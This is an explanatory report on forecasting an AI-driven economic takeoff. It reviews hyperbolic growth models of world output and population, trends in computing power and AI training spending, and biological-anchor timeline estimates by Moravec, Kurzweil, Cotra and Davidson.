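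Roodman tested the equation by fitting it to the data before a given year and comparing its predictions with what happened next. When he fitted it to data up to 1700, actual GWP in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the simulated outcomes. GWP in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile, even though the data for those fits included the fast growth of the preceding years. Three such results in a row would be very unlikely if the equation were right, so the 19th century looks like a break with the earlier pattern. The four most recent results, all since 1990, are at low percentiles because growth was slower and steadier than the equation predicted.

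Growth since 2000 has fallen far short of the hyperbolic trend. A smooth curve that reaches infinity in 2047 implies growth of about 6.4% in 2019 and 8.5% in 2026. Gross world product doubled from 2000 to 2019, which is growth of about 3.7% a year. Hanson's preferred model also implies faster growth than this, at about 5.5% in 2020.

### What the infinity means

Roodman doesn't think GWP can become infinite, but he doesn't think the model should be dismissed for predicting it. The prediction follows from fairly ordinary economics. Robert Solow's standard growth model produces steady growth because it assumes that technology improves at a fixed rate, however much a society invests in research. Roodman shows that if technology depends on investment, as capital does, the model can produce infinite output in a finite time.

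Suppose an economy has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation, it invests enough to double all four. Doubling the labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, so output rises to 4. The economy can now invest four times as much, which takes each input from 2 to 6. Output then rises ninefold, to 36, and the next generation's investment raises each input to 42.

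These inputs follow the same sequence, 1, 2, 6, 42, as Ord's example of a loop that improves in rounds. Like that loop, they never reach infinity because each round takes time, in this case a generation. The infinity appears only when innovation is modeled as a continuous process that spreads around the world instantly. Real innovations take time to adopt, so Roodman expects the acceleration to stop at some point, though possibly only after output has become enormous.

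Running out of natural resources could also stop hyperbolic growth. In another version of the model, without random shocks, Roodman added a stock of resources that economic activity uses up and sunlight slowly replenishes. Adding them brings the explosion forward by a thousand years, but the rapid growth then exhausts the resources and GWP collapses.

Roodman hopes this run is unrealistic. The model fixes how much damage each unit of output does, whereas people could react by switching to cleaner energy. But the run shows that a model can reproduce the past acceleration without predicting endless growth. Roodman concludes more broadly that the world economy is unstable and that a wide range of futures is credible, including explosion and collapse.

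### How much of the ancient record is guesswork?

Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, examined the datasets behind these fits and found very little support for a long hyperbolic trend. Kremer's figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC seem to come from one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. Growth sped up in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but Garfinkel argues that a one-off transition explains this at least as well as an acceleration under way since the Stone Age.

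Even taken at face value, the old figures don't clearly show that the growth rate rose. Garfinkel fitted a rule like Roodman's to the population data up to 1700 and found a B of between roughly −0.2 and 0.5. This range includes 0, which means exponential growth. It excludes von Foerster's value of 1, but its upper end is close to the 0.55 that Roodman estimated for GWP.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who replied to Garfinkel at length, accepted much of the criticism of the data. He gave a calculation that shows how much the evidence for acceleration depends on the population estimate for AD 1. If population grew fivefold between AD 1 and 1700, the same rate would imply about 13,000-fold growth in the 10,000 years before AD 1, which is far too much, so growth must have accelerated. If population only doubled between AD 1 and 1500, the earlier growth would be about 100-fold, which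 is much more plausible, and most of the evidence for acceleration disappears. Christiano thought the estimate for AD 1 could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

He still preferred continuous acceleration. A model with three separate exponentials has more constants to adjust, so it should fit better even if it is wrong, but he thought it fitted the data after 1500 terribly. Garfinkel answered that a transition lasting a few centuries needn't look like a neat sum of exponentials, and that foraging, farming and industrial societies differ so much that they may well have grown in different ways. Garfinkel considered the two accounts about equally plausible.

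Roodman replied that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether B is 1, when any value above 0 leads to a singularity. He agreed that growth may have accelerated in episodes, and that they may all be in the past. But he pointed out that growth in episodes doesn't imply a calmer future. If Hanson's next mode doubled output every few weeks, another mode might follow within days.

*A note on historical economic growth*, on the blog Cold Takes, reaches a similar view. If history turned out to be a series of separate growth modes, the case for explosive growth this century would be somewhat weaker because it would lose some historical support, but the economic models behind it would be unaffected.

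### The end of hyperbolic population growth

The data are much better for recent centuries. In *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, Yakovenko (2025) plotted 1/N against time, where N is population. A hyperbola with r = 2 is a straight line on this chart. The data follow such a line, which reaches zero in 2030, from about 1700 to 2000 and then bend away from it.

Population grew roughly exponentially from 10,000 to 3000 BCE, doubling about every 1,900 years, and then accelerated gently until 1700. If that trend had continued past 1700, there would be about 0.8 billion people today, and the curve would not reach infinity until 3130. Yakovenko attributes the change around 1700 to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels.

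| Fit | Data | Year it reaches infinity |
|---|---|---|
| Von Foerster and colleagues | Population, AD 1 to 1958 | 2026 |
| Hanson's hyperbola | Output, 2 million BC to 2000 | 2004 |
| Roodman | Output, 10,000 BCE to 2019 | 2047 (median) |
| Yakovenko, early trend | Population, 10,000 BCE to 1700 | 3130 |
| Yakovenko, later trend | Population, 1700 to 2000 | 2030 |

The early trend counts against the idea that the singular date could have been predicted centuries ago. Von Foerster and colleagues claimed that Elizabeth I could have predicted their date to within 110 years from the evidence of her day. On Yakovenko's figures, someone who fitted the data up to 1700 would have been wrong by more than a thousand years. The early figures are as uncertain as Garfinkel says, but that uncertainty doesn't make them better evidence for one continuous hyperbola.

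Yakovenko also predicts that population will peak at 8.23 billion in 2030, whereas the United Nations expects a peak in the mid-2080s. The 2030 date results largely from the choice of formula, which replaces the singularity with a peak at the same date and makes the decline a mirror image of the rise. The formula implies that population would fall to 5.8 billion by 2062, an average loss of about 75 million people a year. The departure from the hyperbola since 2000 is well established and doesn't depend on this forecast.

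### Why the loop broke, and whether AI could restore it

The usual explanation for the break is the demographic transition, in which people have fewer children as they become richer. Kremer's loop requires extra output to lead to extra people. Once parents choose to have fewer children than they could support, extra output raises incomes instead, and the number of potential inventors stops accelerating.

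Scott Alexander (2019), in *1960: The Year the Singularity Was Cancelled*, applies this explanation to the whole economy. The doubling time of world output shortened for most of history, but stopped shortening around 1960. Machines made up for some of the missing people, because a farmer with a tractor can do the work of many, but they didn't replace people in the part of the loop that produces ideas. Population growth would eventually have hit a limit anyway, because people can only have children so fast.

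A reader objected that Alexander's graph exaggerates the break. It plots doubling times against the number of years before 2020, on a logarithmic scale that spreads out the most recent points. Measuring from 2050 or 2100 bunches those points together, and a straight line then passes close to them. Alexander replied with a version by Christiano that plots doubling times against the size of the economy, which requires no reference year, and shows the same break.

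Output growth has slowed less than population growth. Roodman partly attributes this to poorer countries such as China catching up with richer ones, and Alexander notes that a rising share of people have become researchers. Neither trend can continue forever, so on the demographic account, growth will eventually slow unless something else supplies more researchers.

AI might replace the broken link without people having to raise more children. A company with more money could run more AI researchers, whose discoveries would earn more money to run still more of them. The number of researchers could then double much faster than once in a generation. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) argue that automating production, so that machines can make more machines, would greatly raise the growth rate, and that automating research as well would make growth accelerate.

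The historical record gives some reason to think that growth can accelerate when output turns into more researchers, but it can't show how quickly ideas in AI get harder to find, which determines whether the new loop would be hyperbolic. The long period of steady growth in rich countries isn't strong evidence against acceleration. A report from Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker that published Roodman's study, argues that 120 years of steady growth is too short a period to rule out another increase in the growth rate, given how much growth has sped up over history. Christiano describes his conclusion from historical extrapolation as "maybe, maybe not".

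### Nordhaus's tests

An approaching economic singularity should show up in economic statistics before it arrives. Nordhaus (2017) looked for such signs in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*. The cost of a standard computation fell by an average of 53% a year between 1940 and 2014, but this need not speed up the whole economy, because electronic output can't replace goods such as food, and making most things still takes labour, energy and materials.

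Nordhaus argues that whether growth reaches a singularity depends crucially on how easily information can replace everything else. Suppose an economy makes only information, which gets cheaper very quickly, and handicrafts, which don't. If people shift a growing share of their spending to information, overall growth rises towards the rate of the information sector. If they buy only a little more information, handicrafts take up most of their spending and hold growth down. A singularity requires the same kind of substitution in production, with computers replacing labour and other inputs so readily that those inputs no longer limit growth.

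Nordhaus found that, across 89 categories of American consumer spending from 1929 to 2012, those with falling prices tended to lose share, a pattern that holds growth down. Nordhaus also tested whether productivity growth was speeding up and whether a rising share of income was going to capital (the owners of machines, buildings and software), since that share should approach 100% if machines replace workers. Nordhaus concluded that a singularity was not near. In an Effective Altruism Forum discussion of the version published in 2021, one commenter counted two of seven tests as pointing to a singularity more than 100 years away and the other five as failing.

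The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* now keeps a version of these tests up to date. It uses three of Nordhaus's original indicators and nine others. For each one, it simulates the range of values expected from the indicator's behaviour up to 2019, centred on its 2010 level. A recent value at or above the 95th percentile counts as strong evidence of a transformation, and one between the 80th and 95th counts as mild evidence.

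The July 2026 update found no decisive evidence of a transformation:

| Rating | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong evidence | Capital's share of income; software and research as a share of business assets |
| Mild evidence | Real interest rates; computing equipment's share of all equipment; software's share of software and research assets; electricity generation |
| Neutral | Output growth; two measures of productivity growth; two measures of capital's contribution along supply chains; total energy use |

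The two strong ratings don't necessarily indicate a new acceleration, because the test compares both indicators with their 2010 levels, and both had been rising for years before the recent advances in AI. Output and productivity growth, the most direct signs of an economic takeoff, remain close to their historical averages. But these statistics measure AI's effects only after businesses have put it to work, so AI research could speed up considerably before either one changed.

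## How steadily has computing power doubled, and how long can it go on?

The record of computing power is much better than that of ancient population or output, and many forecasts of an AI takeoff depend on it. People often call all growth in computing power "Moore's law", but Gordon Moore, a former chief executive of Intel, predicted only how many transistors, the tiny switches that do a chip's work, would fit on a chip. Computation per dollar, the compute used to train the largest AI models, and the total capacity of the world's AI chips are different quantities that grow at different rates.

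### Four curves, four doubling times

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, gives current rates for the last three rows of this table.

| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time | Period | Changes in the rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | about 1.4-fold | 2 years | since 1975 | Moore's 1965 prediction was 1 year |
| Computation per dollar, AI chips | 1.49-fold | 1.7 years | 2023 to 2025 | nearly flat until mid-2024, then much faster |
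| Training compute, largest language models | 5-fold | 5.2 months | since 2020 | growth across the largest AI models of all kinds slowed around 2018 |
| New AI chip capacity sold each quarter | 2.5-fold | 9 months | since 2024 | about 6-fold in 2023 |

Moore revised the doubling time from one year to two in 1975 (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2011, *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*). Two years is still the usual benchmark. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) compares it with a doubling time of five to six months for training compute between 2010 and 2024.

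Computation per dollar has improved about 1.5-fold a year for six decades, according to Genewein and colleagues, and the recent average for AI chips is almost the same. But the rate has varied widely over short periods. Epoch AI found that computation per dollar improved by only 6% a year from early 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. A forecaster using only one of those periods would have badly misjudged the long-run rate.

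Training compute has grown faster than either, because developers keep spending more on each model. In a 2024 analysis, Epoch AI found that the compute used to train the ten largest models grew 5.3-fold a year from 2010 to 2024, but only about 4.2-fold a year after 2018. The slowdown could have begun any time from late 2016 to mid-2019. Developers may have spent the early years catching up with existing hardware, then needed large, specially built clusters of chips to go further, but Epoch AI is not confident in that explanation.

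The same analysis includes a test of the trend as a forecast. GPT-3, released in May 2020, took about 3 × 10²³ operations to train. At 4-fold growth a year, the largest model of December 2023 would have needed 4 × 10²⁵, and Google's Gemini Ultra used an estimated 5 × 10²⁵. But a forecaster in 2020 couldn't have known to use 4, because the data available then gave 3.2-fold for notable models in general and 6.9-fold for the largest ones. Those rates give forecasts for December 2023 from 2 × 10²⁵ to 3 × 10²⁶, a 15-fold range after only three and a half years.

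Estimates since early 2025 are less reliable because there is less data on the leading companies' models. The largest training run Epoch AI lists is for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. The size of a company's largest run may also have become a poorer guide to its resources. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes companies using a lot of compute on experiments to find better training methods before committing to a long run.

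At the end of 2025, the world's AI chips had a total capacity equal to about 20 million Nvidia H100s. Older estimates of that total's growth include 2.3-fold a year since 2019 for Nvidia's chips alone and 3.3-fold a year since 2022 for all the major designers. The newest estimate, 2.5-fold a year, is for the capacity sold each quarter rather than the total. If sales keep growing at that rate, growth in the total must eventually fall to 2.5-fold a year, because recent sales will make up most of it. Epoch AI sees hints that sales growth is slowing further, but they aren't statistically significant and could reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

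### Has computing improved faster than exponentially?

Nagy and colleagues tested whether a constant doubling time fits the long history of information technology. They used six series, covering storage, bandwidth and speed of calculation, each with and without an adjustment for cost, and included only record-breaking technologies. Five series go back to the nineteenth century, and the calculation data run from mechanical calculators to integrated circuits.

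They fitted the curve dy/dt = βy^(1−λ), where y is performance and β and λ are constants. This has the same form as dA/dt = kA^r, with growth exponent r = 1 − λ. In all six series, λ was significantly below 0, so r was above 1 and the doubling times had been shrinking.

That rules out a single exponential over the whole record, but it doesn't establish a hyperbola, because two exponentials joined at a break fit about as well. After a penalty for their extra parameters, the joined exponentials scored slightly better in five of the six series, though the differences were too small to decide between the two models. Nagy and colleagues also found the dates of the hyperbolas' singularities far too uncertain to be useful.

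Training compute data give even less support to a hyperbola. When Epoch AI resampled its data on the ten largest models 1,000 times, a hyperbola never fit better than a plain exponential. Among notable models of all sizes, it fit better in 24% of the samples.

### How forecast errors grow

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, asked how far ahead anyone can extend a trend like Moore's law. They treated the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift:

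y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

Here y is the logarithm of the cost, μ is the average yearly change in y (the drift), and n is a random shock. In a random walk, each shock has a permanent effect, so the shocks accumulate. If costs instead scattered around a fixed line, an unusually good year would not affect later years.

With plenty of past data, the expected squared error of a forecast is roughly

K²(τ + τ²/m)

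where K is the typical size of a yearly shock, τ is the number of years ahead, and m is the number of past yearly changes behind the forecast. The τ term comes from future shocks. The τ²/m term comes from misjudging the drift, a mistake that every extra year repeats. Once τ is larger than m, misjudging the drift matters more than all the future shocks together.

To test the formula, Farmer and Lafond went back to past dates and forecast the costs of 53 technologies using only the previous six years of data. They made 6,391 forecasts, looking up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with the horizon much as predicted, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted, because a good or bad year tends to be followed by another like it. They added a correction for this. At horizons beyond 11 years, progress also tended to be slightly slower than forecast.

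Their sample makes trends look somewhat more reliable than they are. They began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that had not clearly become cheaper, including nuclear power. A forecaster in the past would not have known which ones to drop.

Transistors show what the formula implies for long projections. Over 38 years of data, μ was −0.50, which halves the cost about every 17 months, and K was 0.24. With the correction included, the results are:

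| Years ahead | Central forecast of the fall in cost | 95% range | When costs could reach the central forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 270,000-fold | 4,200-fold to 17 million-fold | year 18 to year 36 |
| 45 | 6 billion-fold | 10 million-fold to 3.6 trillion-fold | year 35 to year 61 |

A 2025 projection that transistors would reach a certain price in 2050 would have had a range of about 2043 to 2061. For a price projected for 2070, the range would have been about 2060 to 2086. These ranges are probably too narrow. Farmer and Lafond didn't test any forecast beyond 20 years, and their random-walk model puts no limit on improvement, whereas real technologies can run into physical or financial limits. Training compute also has a much shorter record than transistors. With 16 years of data, error in the estimated growth rate would add more uncertainty to a 25-year projection than random variation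 would.

Wright's law, the main rival to Moore's, relates cost to the total amount produced so far instead of to time, but it doesn't provide an independent check. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, found the two laws almost equally accurate, because production has usually grown exponentially too. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) adds that their errors usually have the same direction and a similar size. Their predictions would differ only if production stopped growing exponentially, in which case Wright's law predicts that costs would fall more slowly and Moore's law predicts no slowdown. If Wright's law is right, a limit on spending would also slow the improvement of chips.

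### How much of the growth is spending?

Epoch AI splits the growth of training compute since 2018 into three parts. The number of chips per run grew 1.69-fold a year, the length of runs 1.53-fold, and the speed of each chip 1.41-fold. Multiplied together, these give growth of about 3.6-fold a year, a little below the 4.2-fold measured directly, because many models lack data on at least one part. On a logarithmic scale, more chips account for about 40% of the growth, longer runs for a third, and faster chips for about a quarter.

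Spending accounts for more of the growth than this suggests, since longer runs and faster chips both cost more. Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016, after adjusting for inflation, and is about 200 times as powerful. Epoch AI currently estimates that training costs rise 3.5-fold a year and training compute 5-fold, so a dollar buys about 1.4 times as much compute each year as it did the year before. By that measure, nearly four-fifths of the growth comes from spending. If spending stopped growing and chips kept improving at 49% a year, training compute would double every 1.7 years instead of every 5.2 months.

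Longer runs will probably stop contributing before then. A developer who wants a model by a fixed date can start early and train for longer, or wait and use better chips and algorithms. Suppose the two together improve at a continuous rate g, and a developer fixes both when the run starts. A run of T years then achieves effective compute proportional to

T × e^(−gT)

which is largest when T = 1/g. Epoch AI assumes that algorithms improve 3-fold a year and hardware 1.35-fold. That makes g about 1.4, and the best length is 8.6 months. Since runs have lengthened by about 1.4-fold a year, Epoch AI expects them to reach this limit around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

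Without longer runs, 5-fold growth would become about 3.6-fold, unless developers added chips faster to make up for it. Faster progress in algorithms would also lower the limit on run length. If algorithms improved 6-fold a year, the best run would last less than six months.

### When would spending reach the size of the world economy?

Growth in spending must slow eventually. If the largest training run costs $1 billion and its cost grows 2.5-fold a year, it will cost as much as the whole world produces in a year, about $110 trillion, in under 13 years. Growth in world output of 3.7% a year would add only about six months.

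A growth rate of 2.5-fold a year fits the older evidence. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the cost of training the most compute-intensive models had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. Current rates are higher. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Anthropic's compute spending is growing 4-fold a year and came to almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. That spending covers running models as well as training them, so it isn't the cost of one training run.

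Total investment in AI chips and data centres is larger still. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) projected that it would approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, or almost 1% of world output. The biggest cloud companies had been raising their investment by about 70% a year.

| Spending | Starting level | Growth per year | Years until it equals $110 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
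| Largest training run, older rate | $1 billion | 2.5-fold | 12.7 |
| Largest training run, current rate | $1 billion | 3.5-fold | 9.3 |
| Anthropic's compute | $40 billion a year | 4-fold | 5.7 |
| All AI investment | $1 trillion a year | 1.7-fold | 8.9 |

Nobody expects any of these to reach 100% of world output, so growth must slow before then. At 70% a year, AI investment would reach a tenth of today's world output in a little over four years. The starting level hardly matters, since even if the largest run already costs $10 billion, the time in the second row shortens by less than two years.

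### What limits supply in 2026?

Funding is already getting tighter. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that investment by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of that year. After that, the companies would need borrowing, other outside finance or savings to increase investment further.

The leading AI companies can grow faster than the world's supply of chips for a while by taking a larger share of it. Anthropic and OpenAI used perhaps 15% to 20% of working AI capacity at the end of 2025. In an illustration by Epoch AI, their compute quadruples each year while the world total triples, so their share grows from 20% to about 80% within five years. If the total grows only 2.5-fold a year, as recent sales suggest it eventually will, their share would reach about 80% in three years, around the end of 2028.

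After that, their compute could grow only about as fast as the total. To keep quadrupling it while chips improve 49% a year, the world would have to raise AI investment about 2.7-fold every year. If investment started at $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach about $19 trillion in 2030, more than a sixth of today's world output.

Chips are scarce. In the first months of 2026 the price of renting them rose by about 30%, and Epoch AI thinks the most likely cause is demand from Anthropic and OpenAI. Chip factories have also long been getting more expensive to build. Nagy and colleagues cite a 2004 estimate that their cost doubled every three years.

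Electricity supply has not stopped the growth so far, but it would soon become a severe constraint if recent trends continued. OpenAI's data centres had a capacity of 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. If that capacity kept tripling every year, it would reach about 50 gigawatts by the end of 2028 and 150 by the end of 2029, enough for some 120 million American homes. All the world's AI computing drew tens of gigawatts in mid-2026, comparable to New York State's electricity use.

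A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, so projects already under way largely determine what capacity will be available in 2028. Since August 2024, the record for the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months. The current record-holder, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the capacity of about 1.5 million H100s, and Meta plans a site with 3.7 million by January 2028. If no other site sets a record before then, the record will have taken at least 10 months to double.

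There is no agreed date when these limits will slow the growth of training compute. On its trends page, Epoch AI expects that growth to continue through 2030. Its May 2026 newsletter is more cautious, arguing that within a few years the leading companies must either slow that growth or take over most of the industry's compute.

### Could AI pay for its own growth?

The main argument against these limits is that AI could make the economy grow fast enough to lift them. AI companies' revenue has risen quickly. Anthropic's went from an annual rate of $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and reportedly approached $45 billion by May. Companies can use this revenue to buy more chips and to borrow from investors. But AI revenue can grow for several years without the world economy growing any faster, because AI companies can take customers and budgets from other businesses. That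 source of growth runs out as AI spending becomes a large share of world output.

Beyond that point, the economy would have to grow faster. AI might automate the building of chip factories, power stations and data centres, so that expansion no longer had to wait for human workers. Epoch AI accepts that this could sustain rapid scaling, but thinks 4-fold growth from a base of $1 trillion would be feasible only if AI started to accelerate economic growth dramatically. Economic statistics for July 2026 showed no such acceleration. The new factories and power stations would also have to be built in time, and the first of them would still depend on today's construction industry.

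This makes long extrapolations of compute partly circular. A forecaster who extends 5-fold growth far into the 2030s and finds that a takeoff follows has already assumed much of that takeoff, because without it nobody could pay for the compute.

Compute will keep growing even if the limits hold. If investment stayed flat, companies would keep adding chips to those they already own, and each year's chips would be better than the last. Better software also gets more from the same chips. Epoch AI estimates that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while the underlying computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Genewein and colleagues calculate that, even if investment stopped growing, a workload that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years.

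## How did forecasters arrive at dates between 2050 and 2070?

To date a takeoff from a compute curve, forecasters must choose a level for the curve to reach. For decades, they have based that level on biology, estimating how much computation the human brain does or how much it would take to train a machine to match the brain. They then extend the trend in available computing power to find the year it reaches that level.

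### Moravec and Kurzweil

In *Power and Presence* (1998), Hans Moravec estimated the human brain's computing power from that of the retina. He compared the retina with computer programs that detect edges and motion, and judged that it does the work of a billion instructions a second. The whole brain is 100,000 times larger, which gives 10¹⁴ instructions a second. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he extended past trends and predicted that cheap machines would have this much power in the 2020s.

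Ray Kurzweil instead counted the connections between neurons. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, or 200 times Moravec's figure. Much of the method's appeal is that even a 200-fold disagreement about the brain's computing power moves the date by only 11 or 12 years if computing power per dollar doubles every 18 months.

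The predicted dates still varied. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), Moravec predicted in 1988 that human-level AI would arrive by 2010, then changed the date to 2040 in 1999. In about 2000, Kurzweil and Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, both predicted the late 2020s. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) used estimates of the same kind to argue that superhuman AI would arrive within the first third of this century.

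Moravec's hardware forecast was about right. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a $1,600 graphics card released in 2022, does roughly 8 × 10¹³ operations a second. But a computer powerful enough to run a human-level program still needs the program. Developers now produce AI programs by training them, which takes far more computation than running them.

### Cotra's biological anchors

In *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), written at Open Philanthropy, Ajeya Cotra asked when a developer could afford to train a transformative model, meaning one with at least as profound an effect on the world as the Industrial Revolution. In an interview for AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), Cotra described this as economic growth ten times faster than today's.

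Nobody knew how much compute such a model would need, even assuming the algorithms of 2020. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains that Cotra made six guesses, called biological anchors, and gave each a weight.

| Anchor | Basis for the estimate | Central estimate, in operations | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized model that learns from seconds or minutes of experience at a time | 10³² | 15% |
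| Genome | A model with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same brain-sized model, learning from hours or days at a time | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | The same model, learning from weeks or years at a time | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | All the computation in animals' nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

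The remaining 10% covers the possibility that all six are much too low. The central estimates span 13 orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

A direct calculation for the lifetime anchor gives about 10²⁷. Cotra raised this to 10²⁸ and gave it little weight, partly because engineers rarely match nature's efficiency. The lower figure also implied a substantial chance that DeepMind's StarCraft-playing program, AlphaStar, had already used enough compute to be transformative. For the evolution anchor, Cotra assumed that about 10²¹ of our ancestors were alive at any time and that the average one did as much computation as a nematode, a tiny worm.

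The three neural network anchors carry 65% of the weight. They estimate training compute by taking the computation the brain does per second and multiplying it by the number of seconds of experience a model needs. The amount of experience depends on the effective horizon length, which is roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model has made it better or worse. This takes about a second for a model that predicts the next word, but might take months for one learning to run a research project. Lengthening the horizon from a second to a day multiplies the training compute by 86,400. Cotra considered horizons from one second to a billion seconds, or about 32 years, and called the horizon length the largest source of uncertainty.

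Cotra then forecast what developers could afford. Spending on the largest training run would be $1 billion in 2025 and double every two years, until it reached 1% of the largest economy's annual output. The price of computation would halve every 2.5 years and level off after falling about a millionfold. Better algorithms would halve the compute needed every two to three years, up to a limit that differed between anchors.

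Together, these assumptions gave a probability of about 8% that transformative AI would be affordable by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision.

### One crossing worked out

A simplified version shows where such dates come from. Effective compute is

spending × operations per dollar × algorithmic efficiency

Cotra's original inputs for 2025 were $1 billion in spending and 4 × 10¹⁷ operations per dollar. If algorithms double in efficiency every 2.5 years, they are four times as efficient in 2025 as in 2020. Multiplying the three figures gives the equivalent of 1.6 × 10²⁷ operations with 2020 algorithms.

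Spending doubles every 2 years, and the other two quantities every 2.5 years. Effective compute therefore doubles 1.3 times a year, which is about 2.5-fold annual growth. Spending reaches its cap of roughly $200 billion in 2040. After that, it grows only 3% a year with the economy, and effective compute grows 1.8-fold a year. On this path, effective compute reaches the medium-horizon requirement of 3 × 10³⁴ in 2045.

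| Anchor | Year effective compute reaches it |
|---|---|
| Lifetime | 2027 |
| Short horizon | 2037 |
| Genome | 2040 |
| Medium horizon | 2045 |
| Long horizon | 2055 |
| Evolution | 2071 |

Each extra order of magnitude in the requirement delays the crossing by 2.6 years until 2040 and by 3.9 years after that. The lowest and highest anchors are 13 orders of magnitude apart, so their dates are 44 years apart. The median in Cotra's full model is later than the medium-horizon date here, partly because the model includes ceilings on progress and the chance that no anchor is high enough.

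The growth rates can matter as much as the anchors. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, related questions. Hadshar (2023), in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, fed their answers into Cotra's model without changing the anchors, and the median moved to about 2090. The superforecasters expected spending to double only every 8.4 years and computing prices to halve every 4.1 years. They also expected the largest training run of 2024 to cost $35 million, which was already too low by 2023.

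### Cotra's revisions

By August 2022, Cotra's own median had moved to 2040. The most important reason given in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022) was a less demanding standard for what AI would have to do. The report had imagined AI that could do almost everything a remote worker can, including scientific research. Cotra now thought automating most of AI research would be enough, because AI that could do this could quickly develop AI that did the rest. If people needed ten years to build an AI scientist, AI developers that worked ten times as fast would need one year. AI that automated AI research might not have to learn new skills as efficiently as people do, which made the shorter training horizons more plausible.

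Cotra had also underestimated how much computation a dollar bought in 2020. Newer chips were about 2.5 times as powerful, the rental price was about 2.5 times what large companies paid, and developers used about 1.5 times as much of each chip's capacity as the report had assumed. Together these factors multiply to nearly ten, which makes the crossing in the worked example two and a half to four years earlier.

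DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study pushed Cotra's estimate in the other direction. It found that the best amount of training data grows in proportion to a model's size, N, whereas Cotra had assumed it grows as N^0.8. Because the brain comparison fixes the model's size, needing more data raised the compute requirement. A commenter on Cotra's update objected that developers had just learned to get better models from the same compute, which should bring AI closer, and that the brain comparison was surely too weak to outweigh this. The objection is a good one, because the higher requirement depends on treating the brain's size as a fixed target when developers are free to build a smaller model and train it for longer.

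Cotra has continued to shorten her timelines. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, she estimates about a 10% chance that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2026.

### Adding feedback from automation

In Cotra's 2020 model, better AI doesn't speed up AI progress. In 2023 Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, published a compute-centric model that adds this feedback. It mainly estimates how long it would take to go from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. Davidson weights tasks by their economic value in 2020, and "readily" means businesses could profitably make the necessary changes within a year.

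Davidson's best guess was that full automation needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as 20% automation, though he considered anything from 10 times to 100 million times plausible. He had little evidence for these numbers. GPT-3 used about 300 times as much training compute as GPT-2, and Davidson guessed that two more improvements of that size might be enough to get from 20% to full automation, which suggests a gap of about 100,000 times. Data on human brains suggested a gap of only 100 times. A brain 10% larger goes with about five extra IQ points, and Davidson extrapolated this, "heroically", to a brain ten times as large.

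Without help from AI, rising investment would cover the four orders of magnitude in about 8 years, or 12 with a more careful treatment of bottlenecks. Automation shortens this to 5 years. Davidson then ran many simulations with different values for the uncertain inputs. The median result was about 3 years, with one in ten results below 0.8 years and one in ten above 12.5.

If AI takes over a share x of research tasks, people can concentrate on the rest, which raises output at least 1/(1 − x)-fold. AI can also do much more of its tasks than people did, but the tasks it can't do still limit the total. With Davidson's guess about how strongly they limit it, even unlimited AI would raise output at most 1/(1 − x)³-fold.

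| Share of tasks automated | Smallest increase in output | Largest increase in output |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25-fold | 2-fold |
| 50% | 2-fold | 8-fold |
| 75% | 4-fold | 64-fold |

More research output improves chips and algorithms faster, which raises effective compute and lets AI automate more tasks. In the simplified version of Cotra's model, effective compute takes 14 years to grow from 10³² to 10³⁶, from 2037 to 2051. With Davidson's best-guess inputs, the same increase takes 5 years. The acceleration comes from the structure of Davidson's model, whereas extending an exponential requires assuming a constant growth rate.

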